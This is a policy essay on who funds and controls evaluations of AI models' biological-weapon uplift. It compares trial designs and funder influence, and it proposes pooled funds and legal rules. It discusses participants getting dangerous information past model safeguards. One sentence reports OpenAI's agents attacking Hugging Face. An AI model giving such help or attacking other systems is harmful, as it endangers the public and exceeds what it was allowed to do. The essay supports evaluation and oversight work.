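The best evidence against the cynical view that the payer determines the result comes from comparing tasks within each study, since the payer stays the same. Zhang and colleagues' novices averaged 0.78 out of 1 with AI and 0.17 without it on one programming task, but 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it on a long virology task. The researchers think AI didn't help on the virology task because they had given both groups the key scientific paper, so the model no longer had the advantage of finding it.

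Results in the wet-lab trial varied in the same way. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and did so about six days sooner. They had no advantage in assembling DNA, where the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

Results also depend on how a study measures success. A novice can hand in the model's answer on a written test but has to do laboratory work themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best models alone beat the novices they were assisting on most of the question sets, so many participants would have done better by copying. In the wet-lab trial, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it let them watch someone do the work.

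Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of them. A reader can therefore use the same data to say that AI made no difference to who finished or that it helped more people reach almost every step. To their credit, they report both findings in the abstract.

This doesn't rule out an effect of funding, because the payer often influences the choice of task. A funder who wanted to find a small uplift could pay for a test of a long practical sequence that almost nobody finishes, and one who wanted a large uplift could pay for written questions. There is no sign that either happened here. Hong and colleagues had planned for a large uplift, so the Frontier Model Forum helped pay for a trial whose organisers expected an alarming result.

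Zhang and colleagues' figure is also based on fewer people than the total of 57 participants suggests, because the same ten people supplied all the answers for six of the eight question sets. That is a good reason for caution about the exact size of the effect, regardless of who paid for the study.

### Two seats on the advisory board

The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, which both funded the trial, each had a representative on its advisory board. The board authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design, although the team consulted them on parts of it. It is odd for funders to have a say over publication but not over the design, which raises the question of what this arrangement could have changed.

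The board could hardly have changed the counts. The team registered the trial before it began, kept the staff who measured the results from knowing who had AI, and has published its analysis code. The count of four finishers out of 77 people was already fixed by the time the board had a paper to approve.

The team made two changes that a suspicious reader should check first. After the study ended, it lowered the success threshold for one task because participants had received too little material to meet the original one. It also replaced its planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. It made both changes before anyone on the analysis team knew which results belonged to which group, so neither was a way to get a preferred result.

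The board could have affected the wording, the timing and whether the paper appeared at all. Wording is the least worrying, because readers can check the abstract against the numbers. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper is dated February 2026, which is not suspiciously slow for a study of this size.

The power to block publication matters more for unpublished studies than for published ones. If boards blocked half of all trials with alarming results, each published result would be accurate, but readers would see too few alarming ones, much as they see too few disappointing drug trials. Public registration at least lets outsiders ask what happened to a trial whose results never appeared.

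The two funders, an industry body and a pandemic charity, probably preferred opposite results. Whether this helps depends on how the board made decisions. If it voted by majority, two members out of ten couldn't block anything. If every member had to agree, either funder could have stopped a result it disliked, and having two such funders would have made matters worse.

Readers should therefore trust the 5.2% and 6.6% almost as much as if the funders had stayed off the board. They can reasonably be a little more sceptical of what the paper emphasises, and much more sceptical of any argument that begins "no published trial has shown". The team could have avoided these doubts by letting the funders' representatives advise on hazards but excluding them from the decision on publication.

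Besides holding seats, the developers could influence the study by advising on it. Hong and colleagues thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with the study's design and operations. Three of those companies made the models in the trial. The advice may have been excellent, and a team that wants the filters turned off has to talk to someone at the company. It would still be useful to know what the staff suggested and which suggestions the team accepted, because advice on a study's design can affect its results.

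### Which way the money pushes

The six studies don't fit well with the assumption behind most worries about company funding, that companies want to hear their models are safe. Anthropic found substantial uplift with its own money. OpenAI found a mild effect and pointed out that a different analysis would have made it significant. The wet-lab trial with industry money found no significant difference, but neither did the RAND exercise. Six studies with different tasks can't settle the matter, but they show that the payer is a poor guide to the result.

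Companies can benefit from alarming findings, because a frightening report on a model's abilities also advertises it to customers who want a capable model. A developer that keeps its parameters private may also benefit if lawmakers conclude that powerful open-weight models are too dangerous to allow. Such a company would probably benefit most from a report that its model is extremely capable and its safeguards are excellent, which is another reason to be most suspicious of company-funded praise for safeguards.

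People within a company can also want different things. OpenAI's 2024 report ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs on the team that ran the trial. That team had a reason to show that biological risk deserved more study, even if the sales department would have preferred to drop the subject.

The incentive to find danger can affect evaluators and risk-focused donors even when they are honest. People who choose to work on a danger usually believe in it already, and they may check a finding of no danger more carefully than one that confirms their view.

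The clearest example of this kind of overstatement in the six studies concerns safeguards. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting dangerous information despite safeguards. But they measured only whether participants' notes mentioned difficulty, and their software found no mention of it in 89.6% of cases. Participants who never asked a question that the model would refuse, or who had difficulty but didn't write about it, counted as having had none. In the same analysis, about a quarter of participants with AI had noted a refusal at least once.

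The researchers claimed that current safety methods "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. The safeguards may well have been weak, but what people left out of their notes can't support that claim. Critics would have been right to object if a developer had treated the same omission as proof that its safeguards worked.

Overstated reassurance is just as easy to find. Mouton and colleagues drew a reassuring conclusion that was too strong for a study of 12 teams, even though they work at an institute whose president had urged it to study AI and biological risk. Asking whether a conclusion goes further than the data, in either direction, is often more useful than guessing what the payer wanted.

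### The case against philanthropy-funded papers

*Propaganda or Science* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, is the best-known attack on donors' influence. It checked the biological references in a policy paper that opposed openly releasing the most capable models, and argued that none gave good evidence that such models would help terrorists. The strongest were statements from Anthropic, which relied on data that outsiders couldn't see. Much of the rest led back to one classroom exercise in which students questioned chatbots about pandemics. The exercise had no comparison group using only the internet.

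1a3orn also noticed that Open Philanthropy had funded almost all the papers that seemed weak, and accused it of paying for research that would reach the same conclusion whatever the truth was.

The complaint about comparison groups was right, because showing that a chatbot will answer a question does not measure uplift. OpenAI made much the same point three months later. It cited the classroom exercise and similar work as evidence that models would share dangerous information, but said it was unclear whether the models added anything to what people could already find online.

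Researchers can't publish some of their most persuasive evidence because it would consist of dangerous answers, but that doesn't excuse the lack of a control group. OpenAI, RAND, and Hong and colleagues all compared people with and without AI and published the results without giving away anything useful to an attacker.

A stronger reply is that some of the papers were about what later models might do. The title of one that 1a3orn singled out is a question about releasing the weights of "future" models. A warning about the future can be reasonable before anyone can test it, and Anthropic's later trials suggest this one was not foolish. Still, a policy paper shouldn't cite a forecast as if it were an experiment.

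The accusation about funding is harder to prove, because a donor who worries about engineered pandemics will naturally support researchers who share that worry, and its grantees would mostly agree even if it never interfered. Readers may still mistake ten papers from one circle for ten independent opinions. A donor whose grantees all think alike should therefore fund some sceptics and pay for experiments that could prove either side wrong, whereas a donor who dictates conclusions should stop doing so.

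The later studies give some indication of whether risk-focused funders will do that. Sentinel Bio helped pay for the wet-lab trial, which could have embarrassed people who had warned about AI, and arguably did. SecureBio, which Open Philanthropy supports, co-wrote a study that found a large uplift, but the study included an internet-only group and had at least one task on which AI didn't help. Neither result was fixed in advance, so the criticism is fairer of the 2023 papers than of these.

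### Questions for any report

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, offers a good starting point for judging a report. It asks what threat a test concerns, how the testers built and graded it, how hard they tried to bring out the model's ability, how the model and the human baseline performed, and how the testers interpreted the results. It was designed mainly for benchmarks, so a reader of human trials needs a few more questions about planning, sample size and money:

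1. How close is the task to the threat that the report discusses?
2. Which version of the model did people use, and could refusals have hidden its ability?
3. Did participants have enough time and training to get good help from it?
4. What could the comparison group use, and how well did it do?
5. Who graded the results, and did they know who had AI?
6. Did the researchers fix the main outcome and analysis before they saw the data?
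7. How large an effect could the study have missed?
8. Who paid, who supplied the model, and who could change or stop the report?

The 2024 OpenAI trial and the 2026 wet-lab trial are useful to compare because a single company was in charge of the first, while the second had several funders and an outside board.

| Question | OpenAI, 2024 | Hong and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Task | Written answers on five stages of making a threat; no practical work | Harmless practical work that resembles making a virus; no need to obtain materials or set up a laboratory |
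| 2. Version | No refusals for biologists, ordinary GPT-4 for students; no web browsing or other tools | Current models from three developers, with filters off |
| 3. Time and training | Training, then up to five hours | Four hours of training, then eight weeks; 40% of the AI group never showed a model an image |
| 4. Comparison | Internet only, with students who were more experienced than planned | Internet only; very few people finished |
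| 5. Grading | Outside experts who didn't know who had AI | Laboratory measurements by staff who didn't know who had AI |
| 6. Plan | No registration mentioned | Registered, with later changes disclosed |
| 7. Missed effects | Could detect only very large ones | Had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of finishing |
| 8. Control | OpenAI paid, supplied the model and published | Three funders, two of them on the board that approved publication |

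OpenAI's trial does well on grading, and OpenAI is frank about the trial's limits in its report. The trial is weakest on planning and control, and each weakness makes the other worse, because the company that could gain from a mild result also chose the analysis that produced one. OpenAI could have registered total accuracy as the main outcome with almost no effort. On the published evidence, GPT-4 may have given biologists some help with written answers, so it would be wrong to cite the trial as proof that it gave none.

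The wet-lab trial does better on most of the questions, and its main weakness, the size of the effects it could have missed, has nothing to do with who paid. It had about a one-in-four chance of missing even a threefold increase in the odds of finishing. Its combined estimate is more informative, and makes an increase of more than 2.6 times on a typical task unlikely. But this applies to beginners who used mid-2025 models after a short training course. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, and a developer that cited it to defend a newer model would be ignoring that warning.

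## Rules for funding the whole sector

Readers can ask these questions about every report, but they can't change who hired the evaluator. Changing that requires a rule that covers many developers, whether the industry adopts it or a government imposes it. The rule has to settle who pays for the tests, who chooses the evaluator and who receives the report, which people often treat as a single decision.

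### Three separate decisions

In most tests of AI models, the developer pays, picks the evaluator and receives the report, as a client would in an ordinary contract, but these roles can be separated. Suppose a developer pays the full cost of a week of testing, $51,000, into a central fund. The fund picks the evaluator, who sends the report to the developer and a government institute on the same day. The developer then can't choose a lenient evaluator or withhold a bad result from the institute.

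An evaluator's independence probably depends most on who chooses it. If the developer pays the same fee whoever does the work and has no say in the choice, the evaluator has much less reason to worry about losing the next contract, although it still needs the developer to give it access to unreleased models.

Who receives the test report determines what anyone can do about a bad result. If only the developer sees it, the developer can fix the weakness or ignore it. If a government body also gets the full report, the developer takes a greater risk by ignoring the weakness. But a developer may tell the evaluator less if it expects officials to read everything. The public version can usually come a little later, after someone has checked it for dangerous details.

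### Who should bear the cost

The case for charging developers is that they create the risk and profit from the model. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue similarly in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that the companies with the most to gain from advanced models should pay most of the cost of testing them. There is also an economic reason to charge developers, which is that a company that doesn't pay to check its product for dangers has artificially low costs and will tend to release more risky models than it otherwise would.

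The biggest developers can easily afford these tests. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, four weeks of testing at $51,000 a week would cost $204,000, or about 0.04% of that revenue.

The main objection is that whoever pays gains influence over the findings. Thurnherr and colleagues reply by separating the duty to pay from the work of testing, and they would give companies much less of the work. That separation is incomplete if developers renegotiate their contributions every year, because they can cut them after a harsh report even if they never speak to an evaluator. A formula that fixes each company's payment several years ahead would be much safer.

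The first argument for public money is that the findings protect people who didn't pay for them. Suppose a wet-lab trial costs $1.75 million and its findings would be worth $500,000 to each of six developers. The trial would be worth $3 million to the six together, but none of them would pay for it alone. No company's accounts would include the benefit to everyone else of a lower risk of catching an engineered disease.

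Secrecy is another reason for public money. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that a government institute should itself write tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because the testers may need classified information and deep access to the model. For tests of whether a model helps people by providing unclassified information, they recommend that a government fund several outside groups and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify. They add that much of the work on biological tests needs no security clearance.

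That division of labour seems sensible, with two reservations. Thurnherr and colleagues assume that an uplift study would be fairly cheap to develop, which may be true of written tasks but not of a large wet-lab trial. Their co-authors include people from SecureBio and Apollo Research, the kind of organisation that would receive the grants. This doesn't make the recommendation wrong, but readers of a paper about conflicts of interest may ask whether those affiliations influenced it.

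Taxpayers may object to funding tests for a danger from which private companies profit. A government can meet this objection by recovering the cost from those companies. Illinois already plans something similar on a small scale. The General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes large developers share the state's cost of administering the law. That fee doesn't pay for tests, but a larger one could, and officials could spend it on secret work without giving the companies any control over that work.

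The two cases therefore conflict less than they seem to. Developers can supply most of the money through a fixed charge, while public bodies decide how to spend the part that pays for secret tests or for research useful to everyone.

### Five ways to arrange it

In an appendix to their paper on AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the developer pay, including industry levies, funds run by regulators, and payments by insurers or by businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They don't recommend any of these options yet because there is little evidence about how well each works. The table's comparison of five designs is necessarily rough.

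| Design | Independence | Access to models | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays and discloses it | Weak, since the developer can hire someone milder next time | Good while relations are good | Fast | Poor, since each test needs a new contract |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Better, if the fund chooses the evaluator | Each developer decides | Fast if evaluators are already on retainer | Members can leave |
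| Compulsory levy with assigned evaluators | Probably the best protection from developers | Good if the law requires it | Slow to set up, then fast | Good until the law changes |
| Government tester | Free of developers' money but exposed to politics | Often better than private evaluators get | Fast once it has staff | Depends on public budgets |
| Insurer-driven audits | Insurers want accuracy, but mainly about losses they cover | Good if developers need the cover | Slow until a market exists | Insurers can withdraw the cover |

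Disclosure is the cheapest reform, but readers who know they should discount a report still don't know by how much. Brundage and colleagues fear that evaluators competing for developers' contracts will end up "rubber stamping" the developers' products. They point to financial auditing. After the Enron scandal, American law limited the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audited, but auditors still depended on those companies, and official inspectors kept finding careless work.

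Those inspectors are still worth copying. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an evaluator's accreditation. In biology, this body could rerun a sample of benchmarks and read the full reports behind the public versions. Developers could still hire their own evaluators, but a lenient evaluator would face a real risk of being caught.

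A compulsory levy deals with the problem more directly, because the evaluator's income no longer depends on the developer's goodwill. It is also the closest of the five to the system that worked in Gujarat. But a law can assign evaluators only if there are enough good ones, and it can guarantee them access only if it specifies which model versions they can test and for how many days.

A government also can't easily collect a levy from developers in other countries. This matters less for open-weight models, because the levy could pay for tests of them even if their developers contributed nothing. Domestic companies might resent this, but the risk of misuse is the same whichever companies pay.

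A government tester is the obvious choice for secret work, but relying on it for everything would be risky. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that a public institute could become a "single point of failure" if its budget shrank. They suggest it could also act as a broker, negotiating access for outside evaluators. This could be cheap and very useful, and the broker would also see contracts that are now mostly confidential.

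Insurers may be good funders of tests because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention for this reason. (Two of their many co-authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business.) However, an insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit, and the damage from an epidemic could exceed it.

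Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 each year that a model contributes to an attack causing $100 billion of damage, and the developer's insurance policy pays out at most $500 million. A test that halves the risk saves the insurer an expected $250,000 a year and society as a whole $50 million. Based on one year's savings, the insurer wouldn't pay for the $417,500 benchmark described earlier, although society would save far more than the benchmark's price.

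The insurer may also refuse to cover biological attacks, and a developer that isn't legally liable for an attack has little reason to buy the cover. Koivula and Tlaie accept that AI risks are harder to insure than car accidents because they can be global, and they want stronger liability laws. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments should require explicit insurance for AI risks when they buy AI services. Both ideas would help, but insurance is better suited to frequent, moderate losses, such as those from faulty business software, than to the rare disasters that biological tests concern.

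### The proposed AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie make the most detailed proposal for a pooled fund. The leading developers would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to avoid the legal trouble that can arise when competitors pool money, and industry and civil society would advise it. The Frontier Model Forum could provide the first contributions by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund.

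The proposal also includes eligibility rules for evaluators, an updatable list of approved methods, and a protected way to report interference by a company. Evaluators would have to rotate after a set period with one developer, which would be hard in biology. If only three evaluators qualify and two are busy, the fund may have to either break its rotation rule or use a weaker team.

As an example, Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, mostly data centres and their chips. A company spending $19 billion would pay $9.5 million, and one spending $100 billion would pay $50 million. They consider these amounts comparable to what large American companies pay for financial audits.

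Spending has grown a lot since the July 2025 proposal. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year. At 0.05%, the four would contribute about $363 million. This is an upper bound, since not all of the $725 billion is for AI development. If only a fifth counted, the fund would get about $73 million.

A charge based on capital spending could also miss developers that rent their computers, because they have little capital spending of their own. The companies that own the computers could be charged instead. Charging for all the computing power a company uses to develop models, owned or rented, would be fairer, but the fund would then need figures that companies don't usually publish.

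The biological tests would need only a small part of the money. The budget below uses the earlier cost estimates and assumes that six developers each launch four models a year. Two evaluators test each model for 20 business days. A third evaluator repeats the work on five of the 24 models, about the same proportion of repeat checks as in Gujarat.

| Item | Calculation | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
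| Tests before launch | 24 models, 2 evaluators, 4 weeks at $51,000 | $9,792,000 |
| Repeat tests | 5 models, 1 evaluator, 4 weeks at $51,000 | $1,020,000 |
| New benchmarks | 4 at $417,500 | $1,670,000 |
| Wet-lab trials | 2 at $1,752,000 | $3,504,000 |
| Outside panel to review reports | 53 reports at $3,600 | $191,000 |
| Running the fund | 14% of the above | $2,265,000 |
| Total | | $18,442,000 |

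This is about 5% of $363 million, or a quarter of $73 million. To cover only this amount, the four companies would need to contribute about $2.50 of every $100,000 of their planned capital spending. Adding one 864-person trial like the one described earlier would raise the year's total to about $30 million. Even if these estimates are too low by half, money for biology wouldn't be the main problem.

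Model use is one item that could cost far more than estimated. The estimates include $5,000 a week for it, which is enough for ordinary benchmarks. But METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI when it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Spending that much on each of the 24 models would add $9.6 million. The fund should have money for this so that evaluators don't have to rely on gifts from the company they are testing.

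Qualified people would be harder to find than money. At the hours assumed in the one-week budget, the 53 tests would take about 69,000 hours, or 38 people working full time for a year. Many of them would have to be biologists. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised groups testing the most advanced models, including government institutes, employ only a few hundred people across all kinds of risk. A fund that suddenly had $363 million would mostly drive up salaries. It would do better to start small and pay for training, so that it has more evaluators to choose from in a few years.

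The fund's other weakness is that developers could leave. If six companies split the $18.4 million equally, each would pay about $3.1 million, and if one left, the others would each pay about $3.7 million. They could easily afford that, but the fund couldn't test the departing company's unreleased models, and a company would be most tempted to leave just after a harsh report. Members should therefore commit both money and access for several years, and the fund should announce when one of them breaks the commitment.

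### A precedent from air pollution

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston has run a voluntary pool of this kind for more than 45 years. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the makers of cars and engines jointly fund it to study how air pollution affects health. The two sides had many reasons to distrust each other's science.

A 1977 law required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. According to the Health Effects Institute's *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions*, the result was "dueling, defensive science" that didn't advance anyone's understanding. The head of the EPA and the industry's chief executives agreed there must be a better way, and HEI began work in 1980. The law already required the companies to do this testing when they joined the pool. Most AI developers have no comparable duty, so they have less to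 gain from sharing the work.

HEI has an independent board. According to MDWiki's *Health Effects Institute*, one committee selects and oversees the research, and a review committee that has no part in that work evaluates the results. A fund for AI tests could easily copy this separation. The people who picked an evaluator have a reason to defend its work, so someone else should decide whether its conclusions follow from the data. HEI spent about $400,000 on reviewing studies in the year to June 2025, or 8% of what it spent on the studies themselves.

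The Health Effects Institute's funding has been less steady than its structure. Its *HEI Sponsors* page describes support from the EPA and the motor industry as typically balanced, and the EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) puts the agency's core grant for 2015 to 2020 at $25 million. But the accounts in the *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) show that the EPA's grant for air pollution research fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in a year, while industry contributions stayed near $5.3 million. Industry's share of the two combined therefore rose from 55% to 70%.

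The EPA paid HEI slightly more overall, because its contracts for energy research grew from $2.4 million to $5.1 million. But money for one programme is less useful than a general grant, because HEI can't move it to whatever question seems most important. HEI also spent $2.5 million more than it received that year. Its net assets fell to $5.9 million, from $10.6 million two years earlier, although the timing of grants can distort accounts over so short a period. A fund for AI tests could have the same trouble if a government promised to match industry's money and then didn't. It would need a reserve, or a rule that industry's share of the votes doesn't rise with its share of the money.

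HEI also started slowly. GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by the audit office of the US Congress, found that six years after its launch HEI had 49 projects under way, at an estimated cost of $15 million, and had completed four. That pace would be poor for testing a model due for release next month, but more tolerable for wet-lab trials and new benchmarks, which take months anyway.

HEI's job is easier than an AI evaluator's in one way. Its researchers can measure the air beside a road without asking a car company, they mostly study pollutants that many makes of car produce, and they don't have to decide whether one company's new car is safe to sell. HEI is therefore a good precedent for funding shared research, but a weaker one for judging a funder's unreleased AI model. Its annual income of $13.3 million is close to what the biological budget would require.

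### What the law now requires

Governments have begun to make rules about outside assessment, but none of the main ones creates a pool or assigns evaluators. By July 2026, Illinois had become the first American state to require independent audits of the largest developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits must start in 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if that is later. NPR's September 2026 statement that no law requires outside evaluations overlooks these audits, though it is correct about tests of what models can do.

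The auditors will check whether the company has followed the law's requirements and whether its internal controls work, but they don't have to test the model on biology. In the version of the bill available from the Illinois General Assembly, which may differ from the final law, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with biological weapons. The plan must cover how the company uses outsiders to assess those risks. When the company releases a new model, it must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, but the text sets no minimum for their involvement.

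The law could still lead to more outside testing. If a developer's plan promises 20 days of biological testing by an outside group, the auditor can check whether the testing happened, and the state can fine the developer up to $1 million for a first violation of its plan and up to $3 million for later ones. But a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less, so the law gives careful developers a reason to write vague plans.

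The definition of catastrophic risk also affects which tests are useful, because it excludes risks from information that people could find publicly, in much the same form, without an AI model. An uplift trial with an internet-only group is well suited to testing whether a model helps people more than public sources do, which a benchmark score alone can't show. If a model gives no secret information but helps a beginner find, understand and combine public sources, it isn't clear whether a court would count that as a catastrophic risk.

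Illinois has chosen a careful form of developer-pays on the three decisions. The developer hires the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted material, though the developer may insist on precautions, such as having the auditor read it on site. The developer receives the full report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get a redacted copy.

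These rules cover bribes and shareholdings, but they apparently let a developer that dislikes this year's audit hire a different firm next year. The developer also makes the first decision about what to redact from a report on itself, although it must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. Giving the state's own experts the full report would reduce both problems at little extra cost.

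California has concentrated on who may check AI models. SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) page, and the state has until January 1, 2028, to certify independent organisations to verify the models. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 813, written before the final version, covers audits of compliance with state law and assessments against an advanced safety standard.

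Neither California law appears to force a developer to commission a test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), written before California's governor signed the two laws, notes that the main AI safety laws in California and New York don't require independent audits either. Whoever wants the verification will presumably pay for it. A future fund could still use the certified list to decide which auditors it could safely assign. A register of tests would help readers more than a register of auditors, because it would reveal tests that a developer had commissioned but never published.

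The European Union's code of practice covers outside tests of models as well as access to them. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies that sign it must get independent external evaluations, including after release, if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Many developers had signed by January 2026, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

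The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator could matter a lot in biology, where specialists are scarce. A developer that offers four days' access at short notice may truthfully report that nobody suitable was available. Paying evaluators to keep a team ready would make the exception harder to claim. The European Commission's contract with SecureBio's consortium should also help, by building biological expertise that no developer pays for.

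In the White House accord of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, NPR reports. The pledge is not legally binding. Because either an auditor or an evaluator would do, a company could satisfy the pledge by hiring an accounting firm to check its procedures, without having a virologist test the model. The companies will presumably choose and pay the auditors or evaluators themselves.

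A state that wanted to go further could require developers to pay, as Illinois does, draw up a list of approved evaluators, as California plans to, and have an official assign one from the list to each new model. The law would also have to require a test of the model's biological abilities, with at least 20 business days of access to a helpful-only version. Developers would pay roughly what they would now for a test of the same length, but they would no longer choose the evaluator.
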